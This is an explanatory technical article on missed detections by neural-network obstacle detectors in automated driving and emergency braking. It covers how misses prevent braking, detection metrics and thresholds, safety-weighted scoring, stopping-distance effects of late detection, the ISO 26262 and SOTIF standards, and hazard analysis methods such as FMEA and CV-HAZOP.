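# Missed detections and other qualitative perception errors in learned obstacle detection: their place in safety analysis and in braking failures

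## What is a missed detection, and how does it keep a vehicle from braking?

A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that a vehicle's obstacle detector does not report. The detector is software that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of the things around the vehicle. In most current designs it is a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Driverless cars and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision, both rely on this list to decide when to brake. If an object is missing from the list, the system has no distance or speed for it and does not brake for it.

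Detectors also report objects that do not exist, label a pedestrian as a cyclist, or place a real car several metres too far away. Missed objects matter most for braking, and following a single obstacle from the sensor to the brakes shows why.

### From the sensor to the brakes

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a country road toward a pedestrian standing in its lane. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the complete design of a braking system for such cases, a demonstrator called SMIRK that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object ahead, software calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Once that time falls below four seconds (about 56 m at 50 km/h), the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. Two checks follow, one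 for images unlike the training data and one for physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both, the car brakes at full power.

If the camera network draws no box, the car does not brake, even though the radar has already detected something on a collision course. SMIRK acts only on what the network confirms. This rule keeps the car from braking hard for a traffic cone, but it also means that a miss by the network alone can prevent braking.

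Other vehicles arrange the parts differently but keep the same order, which *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) summarises as perceive, plan, act. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) expresses the vehicle's response as R = DP(W + E), where W is the true surroundings, E is the perception error and DP is the driving policy (the software that chooses the manoeuvre). The policy receives only the sum W + E, so an empty road and a road with an undetected pedestrian give it the same input and therefore lead to the same command.

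Missing an obstacle in one image does not necessarily cause harm. SMIRK processes ten images a second, and a car at 50 km/h takes about three seconds to get from 56 m away to the last point at which it can still stop, so the system has about thirty images in which to detect the obstacle. Many systems also have a tracker, which links detections across images, predicts where a known object should be, and keeps it on the list through a short gap in detections.

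The tracker can bridge a gap in detections only for an object it is already tracking. To avoid reacting to false detections, designers often add a confirmation rule, which accepts an object only after a set number of detections in a set number of images. An object that the detector misses from the outset is therefore never accepted. The tracker must also drop objects that go undetected for a while, or its list would fill with objects that have left the scene. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway simulations in which a vehicle ahead that vanished for more than 0.4 s counted as a new object when it reappeared, and braking began 0.6 s late on average. The 0.4 s limit applies to the one controller simulated, and other designs would have different limits.

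Real gaps can be much longer. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case from recorded traffic in which a detector missed a car driving ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. By the study's measures, avoiding the car by braking alone would have required 10 m/s², the maximum on the scale, while a gentle lane change would have been enough. If the car is missing from a system's list of detected objects, nothing on that list triggers the system to brake or change lanes for it.

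Remembering earlier results can also cause missed detections. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so if it mistakenly rejects a pedestrian once, the system ignores that pedestrian for the rest of the approach, however clear the later images are.

### Counting hits and misses

Testers run the detector on images in which the true position of every object is known, and compare the boxes it predicts with the true ones. The boxes rarely coincide exactly, so testers need a rule for what counts as a match. They usually use intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) requires a value above 0.5 for a match. This is stricter than it sounds, because a predicted box of exactly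 the right size fails if it sits half a pedestrian's width to one side, where the shared area is only a third of the total.

With a matching rule in place, the counts follow:

- A true positive is a real object with a matching box.
- A false positive is a box that matches no real object.
- A false negative is a real object that no box matches.

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN). The miss rate is the share it missed, FN / (TP + FN). If a test set holds 100 pedestrians and the detector matches 93 of them, recall is 93% and the miss rate is 7%. True negatives have no useful count because every image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not draw, as Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) point out in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*. Engineers therefore often state false alarms per image.

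What counts as a miss depends on the rule for matching predicted boxes to true ones. Rønnestad's team measures the distance between the centres of the boxes instead of their overlap. Borg and colleagues use overlap, but count a miss only when the network draws no box at all, so a badly fitting box counts only as a false positive. Under Feifel and colleagues' rule, the same box would count as both a false positive and a miss. Borg's team shows a case in which the predicted box scores only 0.3 for overlap, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian, below the visible arm, makes the true box much larger. This counts as an error, although braking in response to the detection would have been right.

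A second ambiguity matters more for safety. These tests count each image separately, so a pedestrian who appears in thirty images counts thirty times, even if all thirty come from one encounter, meaning one whole approach to an object. A miss rate of 7% per image could mean that the detector misses every pedestrian in about two images out of thirty, a gap that a tracker can bridge. It could also mean that the detector misses seven pedestrians in a hundred in every image until the vehicle reaches them. Which is closer to the truth depends on how strongly misses in successive images are correlated, which a later section covers.

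### Why a lower threshold does not solve the problem

The network gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Some real objects score as low as phantoms, so no threshold removes all errors. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) reports correct detections of distant objects with scores of only 0.3 to 0.6. A lower threshold keeps more of these detections, but it also keeps false ones with the same scores, such as shadows and signposts.

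Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the trade-off between misses and false alarms for YOLOv8x, a widely used off-the-shelf detector. They chose a threshold meant to hold misses to 20% of the objects in an image on clear days. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Lowering the threshold enough to return to 20% at night produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. These figures show how many false alarms can result from limiting misses at night, but they cover all labelled objects, near and far, and come from a detector that had not been adapted to the task, so they do not describe a production car.

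The same authors express the choice as a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a designer would accept to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a given box holds a real object. Keeping the box adds 1 − p false alarms on average. Dropping it adds p misses on average, which the designer considers as bad as λp false alarms. The designer therefore keeps the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a designer who weighs both errors equally, and about 9% for one who would accept ten false alarms to avoid a miss.

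People disagree about how high λ should be because they disagree about how much harm a false alarm does. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, treat phantom objects as a nuisance, not as critical to safety. Borg and colleagues rate braking for a phantom as potentially fatal and harder to control than a missed pedestrian, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but has no chance to counteract sudden full braking. The harm depends largely on how long the false alarm lasts and on the traffic behind. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h, a false alarm that causes one second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the next car follows within 20 m. A phantom in a single image matters little because a tracker would filter it out, but a designer who lowers the threshold far enough to get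 phantoms in every image can no longer count on that filter.

Development teams therefore choose the threshold by starting from either false alarms or misses. Borg's team allowed one false alarm per thousand images, which gave a threshold of 0.448, and then checked that the resulting misses were tolerable. Feifel and colleagues started from the misses and looked for the highest threshold at which a detector still found as many as it could of the clearly visible pedestrians within 22 m, their estimate of the distance needed for an emergency stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road. Even the best of their 44 detectors then produced about one false alarm for every two images. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes lowering the threshold when the image is poor. This would recover some pedestrians in rain or darkness, but the night-time figures above suggest that each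 object recovered in those conditions adds the most false alarms.

Lowering the detection threshold does not recover every missed object, because the network produces no usable box for some of them. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, 11 to 18% of objects went undetected even at a threshold of 0.001. The share is far smaller for large, nearby pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors that Feifel's team trained missed one of the 348 such pedestrians in the test set, and the other 37 missed none. This is a good benchmark result, but the missed pedestrian was close and in plain view.

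The trade-off also appears in components after the detector. SMIRK checks for unfamiliar images to suppress phantoms. On the final test images within 80 m, this check cut false positives from 330 to 23, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised misses from 210 to 2,972. The system still met its targets. A team that tracked only false positives would have seen an improvement and overlooked the added misses.

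### Errors in kind and errors of measurement

A qualitative error is a missed object, an invented one or a wrong class. A metric error is an error in a measured quantity, such as distance or speed, for an object that the detector did find. If the distance is 10% off, the braking software still has an object to brake for, and engineers can add a safety margin to allow for the error. A margin doesn't help when the detector misses the object, because the software then has no object to brake for.

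Authors classify perception errors differently. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish existence, classification and state uncertainty, where state covers position and speed. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists false negatives, false positives, misclassifications and parameter errors, and Piazzoni and colleagues add a category for errors that develop over time, such as a lost track. *The missing link* (2021) uses "misperception" for any frame in which the output differs from the truth. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, sort mistakes by consequence, into those that make driving unsafe and those that make it uncomfortable.

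The boundary between misses and other perception errors is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Oboril and colleagues group misses with errors that make an object seem farther away or faster than it is, since all of them lead the planner to treat an unsafe situation as safe. Their calculation represents a missed object as one at infinite distance. Buerkle and colleagues note that a large position error can count as a miss in one place and a phantom in another. A wrong class can also amount to a miss. SMIRK brakes only for pedestrians, so it doesn't brake for a person the network labels as something else, whereas a car that brakes for anything solid in its lane would still brake.

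### What half a second costs

A detection that comes too late causes some of the same harm as a missed one. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. If it brakes at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 13.8 m. If the pedestrian enters the object list while the car is at least that far away, the car stops in time (ignoring the response time of the computers and brakes).

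If the detection comes 0.5 s after that last safe moment, the car covers 6.9 m at full speed and has only 6.9 m left for braking. It hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. In general, the impact speed for a delay t is √(2·a·v·t), provided the car starts braking before it reaches the pedestrian.

| Delay after the last safe moment | Distance lost | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 16 km/h |
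| 0.25 s | 3.5 m | 25 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 35 km/h |
| 0.75 s | 10.4 m | 43 km/h |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 50 km/h |

The first tenth of a second of delay does more harm than any later tenth, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, and a delay takes those metres away. A detection that comes a full second late is no better than a miss. For comparison, Oboril and colleagues treat a collision between vehicles as severe once the difference in speed exceeds 30 km/h.

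For trains, which need far longer to stop than cars, *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no miss rate with the distance by which a given share of obstacles will have been detected. This measure also suits cars, since a detector that first reports an obstacle at 5 m succeeds in an image test even though the car would hit the obstacle on the road.

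### Why a miss is not a broken part

A vehicle can miss an obstacle and fail to brake even when none of its parts has failed. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking aid for aircraft that has to recognise a particular sign. The analysis assumes that the camera is working and calibrated and that data is transmitted without errors, but it still lists failure to confirm the sign as a malfunction.

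After training, a network's internal numbers stay fixed, so the same image gives the same output every time. If the network misses a pedestrian in an image, it will miss that pedestrian on every run, even on a new computer, and a second copy of the network running alongside will miss the pedestrian too. Hardware faults are different. Oboril's team gives the example of radiation flipping a bit in memory and causing a miss. In that case, the network would detect the pedestrian if it processed the image again on sound hardware. Hardware fails at random moments, so engineers can state a failure rate per hour for it. With a fixed network, the randomness comes from which scenes the car happens to meet.

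Two international standards for road vehicles follow this distinction. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a flipped bit. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards caused by insufficient performance without any malfunction. If the network misses a pedestrian in low sun because its training images included too few such scenes, the hazard falls under SOTIF. The low sun is a triggering condition, the SOTIF term for a circumstance that exposes a weakness of the system and leads to hazardous behaviour.

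The older standard, ISO 26262, does not easily cover such cases. Hoss and colleagues explain that it depends on engineers being able to specify what a function must do and then verify the product against that specification. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like; the nearest thing to one is the set of training images. A car can therefore satisfy ISO 26262 in every part and still drive into a pedestrian whom its detector missed. Under SOTIF, according to Borg and colleagues, developers test the hazardous scenarios they know of, look for ones they do not know of, and change the function until the remaining risk is acceptably small.

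## Which missed detections are dangerous?

Benchmarks usually rank detectors by average precision. To compute it, testers lower the confidence threshold step by step and record the recall and the precision (the share of reported objects that are real) at each step. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over the object classes. Every real object counts equally, so missing a parked car 80 m away in another lane lowers the score as much as missing a car stopped 10 m ahead in the vehicle's own lane.

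Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cars, of which 20 stand in the vehicle's path within braking distance. A detector that misses 50 distant cars and none of the 20 has a recall of 95%. A detector that misses only the 20 has a recall of 98%, although each of its misses could end in a crash.

### Errors that change the braking decision

Oboril and colleagues, at Intel and Mobileye, use "Type II" for all errors that make a situation look safer than it is, including misses. Type I errors, such as phantom detections, make it look more dangerous.

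Many errors of both types do not affect the driving, so the team adds two narrower definitions. An error is safety-relevant if it changes the planner's safety decision, so that the vehicle makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or omits a necessary one. A safety-relevant error is severe if it can cause a collision in the top two of ISO 26262's four injury classes, which cover serious and fatal injuries.

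For a vehicle following another, a Type II error is safety-relevant when

d_per > d_RSS > d_real

Here d_per is the distance that the perception system reports, and d_real is the true distance. d_RSS is the safe distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. When both inequalities hold, the planner treats the gap as safe although it is too short. A missed object counts as infinitely far away, so the first inequality always holds, and the miss is safety-relevant whenever the object is closer than the safe distance.

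Take a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h toward a stationary car. If it reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s², it covers 13.9 m before braking and 48.2 m while braking, so it needs about 62 m. (The full RSS formula also allows for the vehicle speeding up during the reaction time, which lengthens the distance.)

| True distance | Reported distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 55 m | The planner still brakes, so the error is not safety-relevant |
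| 50 m | 70 m | The planner does not brake, so the error is safety-relevant |
| 50 m | none (miss) | The planner does not brake, so the error is safety-relevant |
| 80 m | none (miss) | No emergency braking is due yet, so the error is not safety-relevant |

The miss at 80 m is harmless only for the 0.65 s the vehicle takes to come within 62 m. Whether a safety-relevant miss is also severe depends on when it ends. If the detector first reports the car at 60 m, the vehicle hits it at about 21 km/h, below the team's 30 km/h limit for a severe collision. If the first report comes at 50 m, the impact speed is 50 km/h. At this approach speed, the margin between a miss that causes no collision and one that can cause serious injury is only about 4 m.

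The other car's speed matters as much as its distance. If it is also travelling at 100 km/h and can brake no harder than the vehicle behind it, the safe distance shrinks to 13.9 m, which is how far the following vehicle travels during its reaction time. Failing to detect the car at 50 m then changes no safety decision.

Oboril's team applied the definitions to PointPillars, a detector that works on lidar data, using 25,200 frames of recorded driving. The recordings lacked detailed object speeds, so the team assumed the worst case, in which every missed vehicle was standing still and the vehicle carrying the lidar was driving at the speed limit. PointPillars missed about one object in ten per frame, but only three misses were severe. They lasted 17 frames in all, or about one frame in 1,500. The recordings cover 1.4 hours, so this amounts to about two severe misses per hour for an academic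 detector working alone. A later section explains the paper's model for turning such counts into crash rates.

### Sorting missed pedestrians

The distance test needs the position and speed of every object, which a set of single camera images does not supply. Feifel and colleagues worked with what such images do contain. Their test set, CityPersons, consists of street scenes with a box around each pedestrian, and the underlying images also have labels that assign each pixel to a person, a car, a plant and so on. From these the team sorted the pedestrians in the test images into five categories:

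- Foreground (348 pedestrians): clearly visible and at least 190 pixels tall, which corresponds to a distance of about 22 m or less.
- Background (1,269): clearly visible but smaller in the image.
- Environmental occlusion (364): partly hidden by objects such as cars, signs or plants, or cut off by the edge of the image.
- Crowd occlusion (438): partly hidden by other pedestrians.
- Ambiguous occlusion (130): partly hidden by both.

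The usual score for this test set is the log-average miss rate, which averages the per-image miss rate over nine thresholds, chosen to give between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. The score covers only a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians, those at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible according to their boxes. Feifel's team found that this subset leaves out some people who stand directly in front of the car.

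The team's alternative computes the same average for one category at a time. It counts only "ghost" detections, which have no pedestrian near them, as false alarms, because a box of the wrong size around a real pedestrian disturbs driving less than a box around nothing.

The team trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four backbones, using different random starting values for each run. A backbone is the part of a network that extracts features from the image. The table gives the average miss rates.

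| Backbone | Standard score | Foreground score, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The best backbone stays the best, but the second-best drops to last place and the worst rises to second. The standard ranking exactly matches the ranking for background pedestrians, as expected, since they outnumber foreground pedestrians by nearly four to one. The new ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Each foreground pedestrian accounts for 0.29 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals of the top two backbones overlap (1.2 to 2.0% and 1.2 to 2.5%). MDLA-UP-34 has more clearly fallen behind the leader, since its interval is 2.5 to 3.1%.

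The categories describe how a pedestrian looks in the image, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is to miss them. Someone waiting on the pavement 15 m away counts as foreground. A child stepping out from behind a parked car 8 m ahead may be classed as environmental occlusion and so be left out of the foreground score, although few misses would be more dangerous.

### Weighting each object by its danger

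Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, replace categories with a weight between 0 and 1 for each object. They compute it from three quantities: the object's present distance d, the distance r at which it will pass the vehicle if both keep their present velocity, and the time t until that moment. Each quantity has a limit beyond which it no longer counts, called D, R and T here:

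- κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²)
- κ_r = max(0, 1 − (r/R)²)
- κ_t = max(0, 1 − (t/T)²)

The weight of the object combines them:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

For an object that is moving away, κ_r and κ_t are zero. Safety-weighted recall is then the share of the total weight that the detector found:

R_S = Σ κ′(found) / [Σ κ(found) + Σ κ(missed)]

The prime marks weights that come from the detector's own estimates of position and speed. Ordinary recall is the special case where every weight is 1.

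In this example, a vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h with three cars ahead of it. Car A is stopped 10 m ahead in the same lane. Car B is parked 40 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side. Car C is 20 m ahead and pulling away. One detector misses only A and another misses only B, so both have an ordinary recall of 67%. The table uses two settings from Ceccarelli and Montecchi's experiments and assumes that both detectors estimate positions and speeds perfectly.

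| | D = 25 m, R = 5 m, T = 2 s | D = 30 m, R = 20 m, T = 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of car A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight of car B | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Weight of car C | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| R_S of the detector that misses A | 47% | 61% |
| R_S of the detector that misses B | 73% | 61% |

The score separates the two detectors correctly with the narrow limits, but with the wide ones, a miss that could cause a crash within about a second scores no worse than a miss of a parked car that the vehicle will pass. This happens because R = 20 m gives nearly full weight to anything that will pass within a few metres, and one high component is enough to make the whole weight high. The primed weights introduce a second weakness. If a detector places detected objects too close, their weights rise and can make up for a missed object.

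Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 labelled 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore. They combined R_S with a precision weighted in the same way to obtain a critical average precision, and computed it for 1,500 settings of the three limits. When detections counted if they were within 4 m of the true position, ranking the detectors by critical average precision gave a different order from the standard ranking in 1,425 settings. When they had to be within 0.5 m, the order differed in 567.

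The detector with the highest ordinary average precision, REG1.6, often lost its lead to SSNREG on the critical measure. With a 2 m matching distance, REG1.6 scored 0.874 to SSNREG's 0.872 on the ordinary measure, but 0.884 to 0.891 on the critical one. This setting was chosen because the rankings differed so much, yet the margins are under one percentage point, and each detector was a single trained network. Feifel's repeated training runs gave confidence intervals of up to 0.9 points for the average of 11 runs, though on a different score, so a reversal this small could come from chance in training.

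### Using a planner to set the weights

Another approach uses a planner to weight detection errors. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run yields probabilities for where the vehicle will be over the next moments, and their score, planning KL divergence (PKL), measures how much the two sets differ. A score of zero means that the detection errors made no difference to the plan. People who were shown scenes on which PKL and the standard metrics disagreed sided with PKL 79% of the time.

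Rønnestad and colleagues compared PKL with the weights of two team members, Ceccarelli and Montecchi. In one example, the vehicle turns right at a junction while two cars cross in front. SSNREG had slightly better safety-weighted recall than a PointPillars detector (99.8% against 98.9%) and far better weighted precision, because PointPillars reported two phantom objects just ahead of the vehicle. But PointPillars had the better PKL score, 0.7 against 3.7 for SSNREG, where lower is better.

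The team then deleted the nearest car from each detector's output. For SSNREG, safety-weighted recall fell to 72%, while PKL improved slightly, from 3.7 to 3.3, because the path planned without the nearest car happened to lie closer to the ideal one. A planner-based score shows only whether an error changed the plan in one scene, so a serious miss can go unpenalized when the planner happens to choose a good path.

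Across 894 scenes, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.58 in scenes with at most four cars when the team removed some detections near the vehicle, so the measures agree best on the simplest and most obvious misses.

### Newer metrics and the missing definition

Work since 2025 has mostly added the expected harm. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) combines speed, direction, distance, size and potential damage in a single score. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this approach and multiplies each object's criticality, meaning how necessary it is to detect the object, by the severity of a possible collision. For pedestrians, the severity comes from a model fitted to real accidents. In that model, a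 40-year-old has about an 80% chance of serious injury when hit at 50 km/h and a 34% chance at 30 km/h. A 30 km/h threshold for severe collisions between cars therefore does not apply to pedestrians.

The *EPSM* score also gives extra weight to the worst misses in a scene. The worst miss counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, and the second-worst counts four times as much. This makes it harder for correct detections to mask a fatal miss, as forty of them can in a plain weighted average.

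All these scores need a rule for deciding which objects are critical, and the field has no standard one. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested the common rules on simulated accident scenes. Time to collision picked out only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical, because it ignores anyone who is not already on a collision course. RSS, the basis of Oboril's distance test, picked out 28%. A new rule that allows for pedestrians suddenly changing direction picked out 45%. The labels also come from rules, one of which resembles the new method, so these figures measure agreement between rules rather than accuracy in predicting crashes.

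The number of missed detections counted as dangerous can depend heavily on the rule used to predict collisions. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* rates each missed object by the hardest braking needed at any moment to avoid it. On nuScenes, 70 to 84% of missed objects never required more than 2 m/s², which is comfortable braking. The method first filters out objects that could not collide with the vehicle within five seconds. A cautious filter, which allows for every movement within set acceleration limits, left 2,946 misses that required at least 4 m/s². A strict filter, which follows only one predicted path for each object, left 47. The cautious count is clearly too high, since about 90% of the missed cars in it were off the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. The strict count may be too low because it leaves out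 collisions caused by a later swerve or turn.

### Do weighted scores predict crashes better?

Detectors with higher average precision tended to cause fewer collisions in simulated driving. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car, driving each over 36 routes. Ordinary average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions (ignoring the sign), and giving nearby objects more weight raised this to 0.955. The two planner-based measures tested, simpler relatives of PKL that compare planned paths point by point, had weaker correlations of 0.77 and 0.65.

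So the average is informative about safety, at least when the detectors differ widely. The 16 detectors came from eight designs, each taken halfway through training and again at the end, and a better-trained detector tends to find more objects both near and far. The correlation is less useful for choosing between two good detectors with similar averages, and it doesn't provide a crash rate for either. Weighting by distance, the simplest correction, brought most of the available gain.

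In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that mAP, the ordinary measure, correlated with the collision rate at 0.70 in their simulations. A score that also checks whether each predicted box covers the side of the object facing the vehicle correlated at 0.93. The researchers then trained a complete driving system, from sensors to planned path, to place boxes more accurately on that near side. Averaged over ten training runs, the system's collision rate on recorded traffic fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, and a team choosing by that score would therefore have rejected the safer version. The training mainly corrected the positions of objects the system had already found, so the result supports safety-weighted scores in general more than any particular way of weighting misses.

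### The same detector in another vehicle

A weight that reflects how dangerous a missed detection is must depend on what the vehicle can do as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector misses a stationary car until it is 25 m away. A passenger car at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 19 m to stop, so it stops in time. A loaded lorry that manages only 4 m/s² needs 31 m and hits the car at about 25 km/h. By Oboril's test, the same miss by the same detector is a safety-relevant error only for the lorry.

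Whether a missed detection is dangerous depends on the planner as well as the brakes. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) treats the planner as any fixed rule that turns a list of objects into an action. It points out that scenes differing in many detections can lead to the same action, while a single missed object can change it, depending on the rule. SMIRK, the demonstrator from the first section, brakes only for pedestrians, so missing a lorry has no effect on what it does. A lorry can still endanger the people in the car, but a score that relies on a limited planner will leave out the hazards that the planner ignores.

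Errors elsewhere in the perception system can also make an otherwise harmless missed detection dangerous. The *EPSM* score accounts for one such case, in which a missed car in the next lane matters much more because the system has also mistaken that lane for the vehicle's own.

Schreier et al. tested all 16 detectors with the same planner and warn that another planner might depend on different objects. Ceccarelli and Montecchi likewise advise developers to set the limits D, R and T from the intended use before choosing a detector. A safety-weighted score is therefore valid only for one combination of detector, vehicle, planner and range of speeds. If a software update allows a car to overtake when it previously stayed in its lane, its developers have to score the detector again, because missed objects in the next lane that didn't affect its driving before can now cause a crash.

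## How does a hazard analysis find the causes of missed detections?

In a hazard analysis, engineers start with an event that could hurt someone and look for everything that could cause it. Here, the event is a car failing to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Engineers can often trace such an event to a faulty line of code in conventional software, but a trained network has no such line, so they look for the circumstances in which it misses people and the weaknesses in its training that explain the misses. The usual methods produce lists of causes and countermeasures, without probabilities.

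### Searching for triggering conditions

The SOTIF standard prescribes a loop, which Borg and colleagues summarise. Engineers write down what the function must do, what could go wrong and what harm would follow. If the risk is acceptable, they record it and stop. A car that does not brake for a pedestrian can kill, so in that case they look for the causes, list the triggering conditions and judge how the system responds to each. If a response is unacceptable, they change the function and start again. Once every response is acceptable, they carry out the testing described in the first section and add any new hazardous scenarios they find to the list.

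An analyst can start the list of causes by describing what the detector has to perceive. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends that a specification for pedestrian detection cover illumination, occlusion, clothing, the density of foot traffic, and the pedestrian's pose and movement. Each feature suggests possible causes, such as low sun, a parked van, a dark coat, or a group in which one person hides another.

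The specification should also state the detection range that each scenario requires, because a condition that shortens the range is dangerous only if the car needs the lost distance. Suppose low sun cuts the range from 80 m to 30 m. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs 14 m to stop from 50 km/h and 55 m from 100 km/h, so low sun is a triggering condition for this hazard only at the higher speed.

How long a condition lasts matters too. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) refines the SOTIF model by working back from the vehicle-level hazard to the sequences of errors that could cause it. The shadow of a lamp post may hide a pedestrian for one image, a gap that a tracker can bridge, but low sun along a straight road can hide the pedestrian for the whole approach.

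### Going through the components

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of the system could fail, what the failure would do to the vehicle and what would prevent it. A fault tree instead starts from the crash and works back to combinations of causes, and is most useful once each cause has a probability. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki adapted FMEA to perception in 2019. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes their method as a classification-specific version of FMEA that identifies the failure modes of perception models and the risk level of each.

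SMIRK, the simulated braking system from the first section, is simple enough to show the principle. Five of its parts can each prevent braking for a pedestrian:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Does not report the pedestrian | The camera network never receives an image to check |
| Time-to-collision calculation | Gives too long a time | The check starts late |
| Camera network | Draws no box | The car does not brake |
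| Check for unfamiliar images | Rejects a real pedestrian | The car does not brake for the rest of the approach |
| Check for impossible detections | Rejects a real pedestrian | The car does not brake |

A detector benchmark measures only the third row. FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, so it is weaker where one circumstance affects several parts. Unusual clothing, for example, could both lower the network's confidence and make the image register as unfamiliar in the check that follows.

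### Guide words along the path of the light

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry, where engineers go through a plant pipe by pipe and ask what would happen with no flow, more flow or reverse flow. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the procedure to computer vision in five steps:

1. They modelled the process as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, strikes objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything that loses information on the way.
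2. They divided the model into seven locations: light sources, medium, single objects, groups of objects, camera optics, camera electronics and algorithm.
3. They described the locations by 52 parameters. Those of the medium include its transparency and the particles in it.
4. They chose 17 guide words. Seven are standard in any HAZOP ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than"), and ten concern space and time, such as "behind" and "faster".
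5. They took each of the 884 combinations of parameter and guide word and asked what it could mean, what would follow and whether the output would suffer.

At least three authors covered each location, and the work took a year and produced 947 entries. The table shortens three entries from *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, an annotated copy of the list. The last column adds a case for the pedestrian hazard.

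| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources, spectrum | Part of | The source emits only part of the expected spectrum | The algorithm misses objects because the scene differs from its training | Under orange street lamps, a blue coat looks as dark as the road |
| Light sources, texture | As well as | The source projects an unexpected pattern as well as the expected one | The pattern mixes with the object's own texture and causes misses | Sunlight through leaves breaks up a person's outline |
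| Groups of objects, transparency | No | All objects are opaque | The algorithm does not detect objects behind other objects | A parked van hides a child who is about to cross |

The guide words are more useful for the second row than for the parked van, because any team would think of the van but few people would write down the second row unprompted.

Zendel's team also tested whether the listed hazards make vision harder. Six experts reduced the list to 289 entries relevant to stereo vision, which calculates distance from two cameras. They outlined examples in three public image collections, and the team ran six algorithms on the images. Wrong distances were between 1.05 and 2.23 times as common inside the outlines as in the images overall. Patches of similar size in random places had roughly average error rates, so patch size does not explain the difference.

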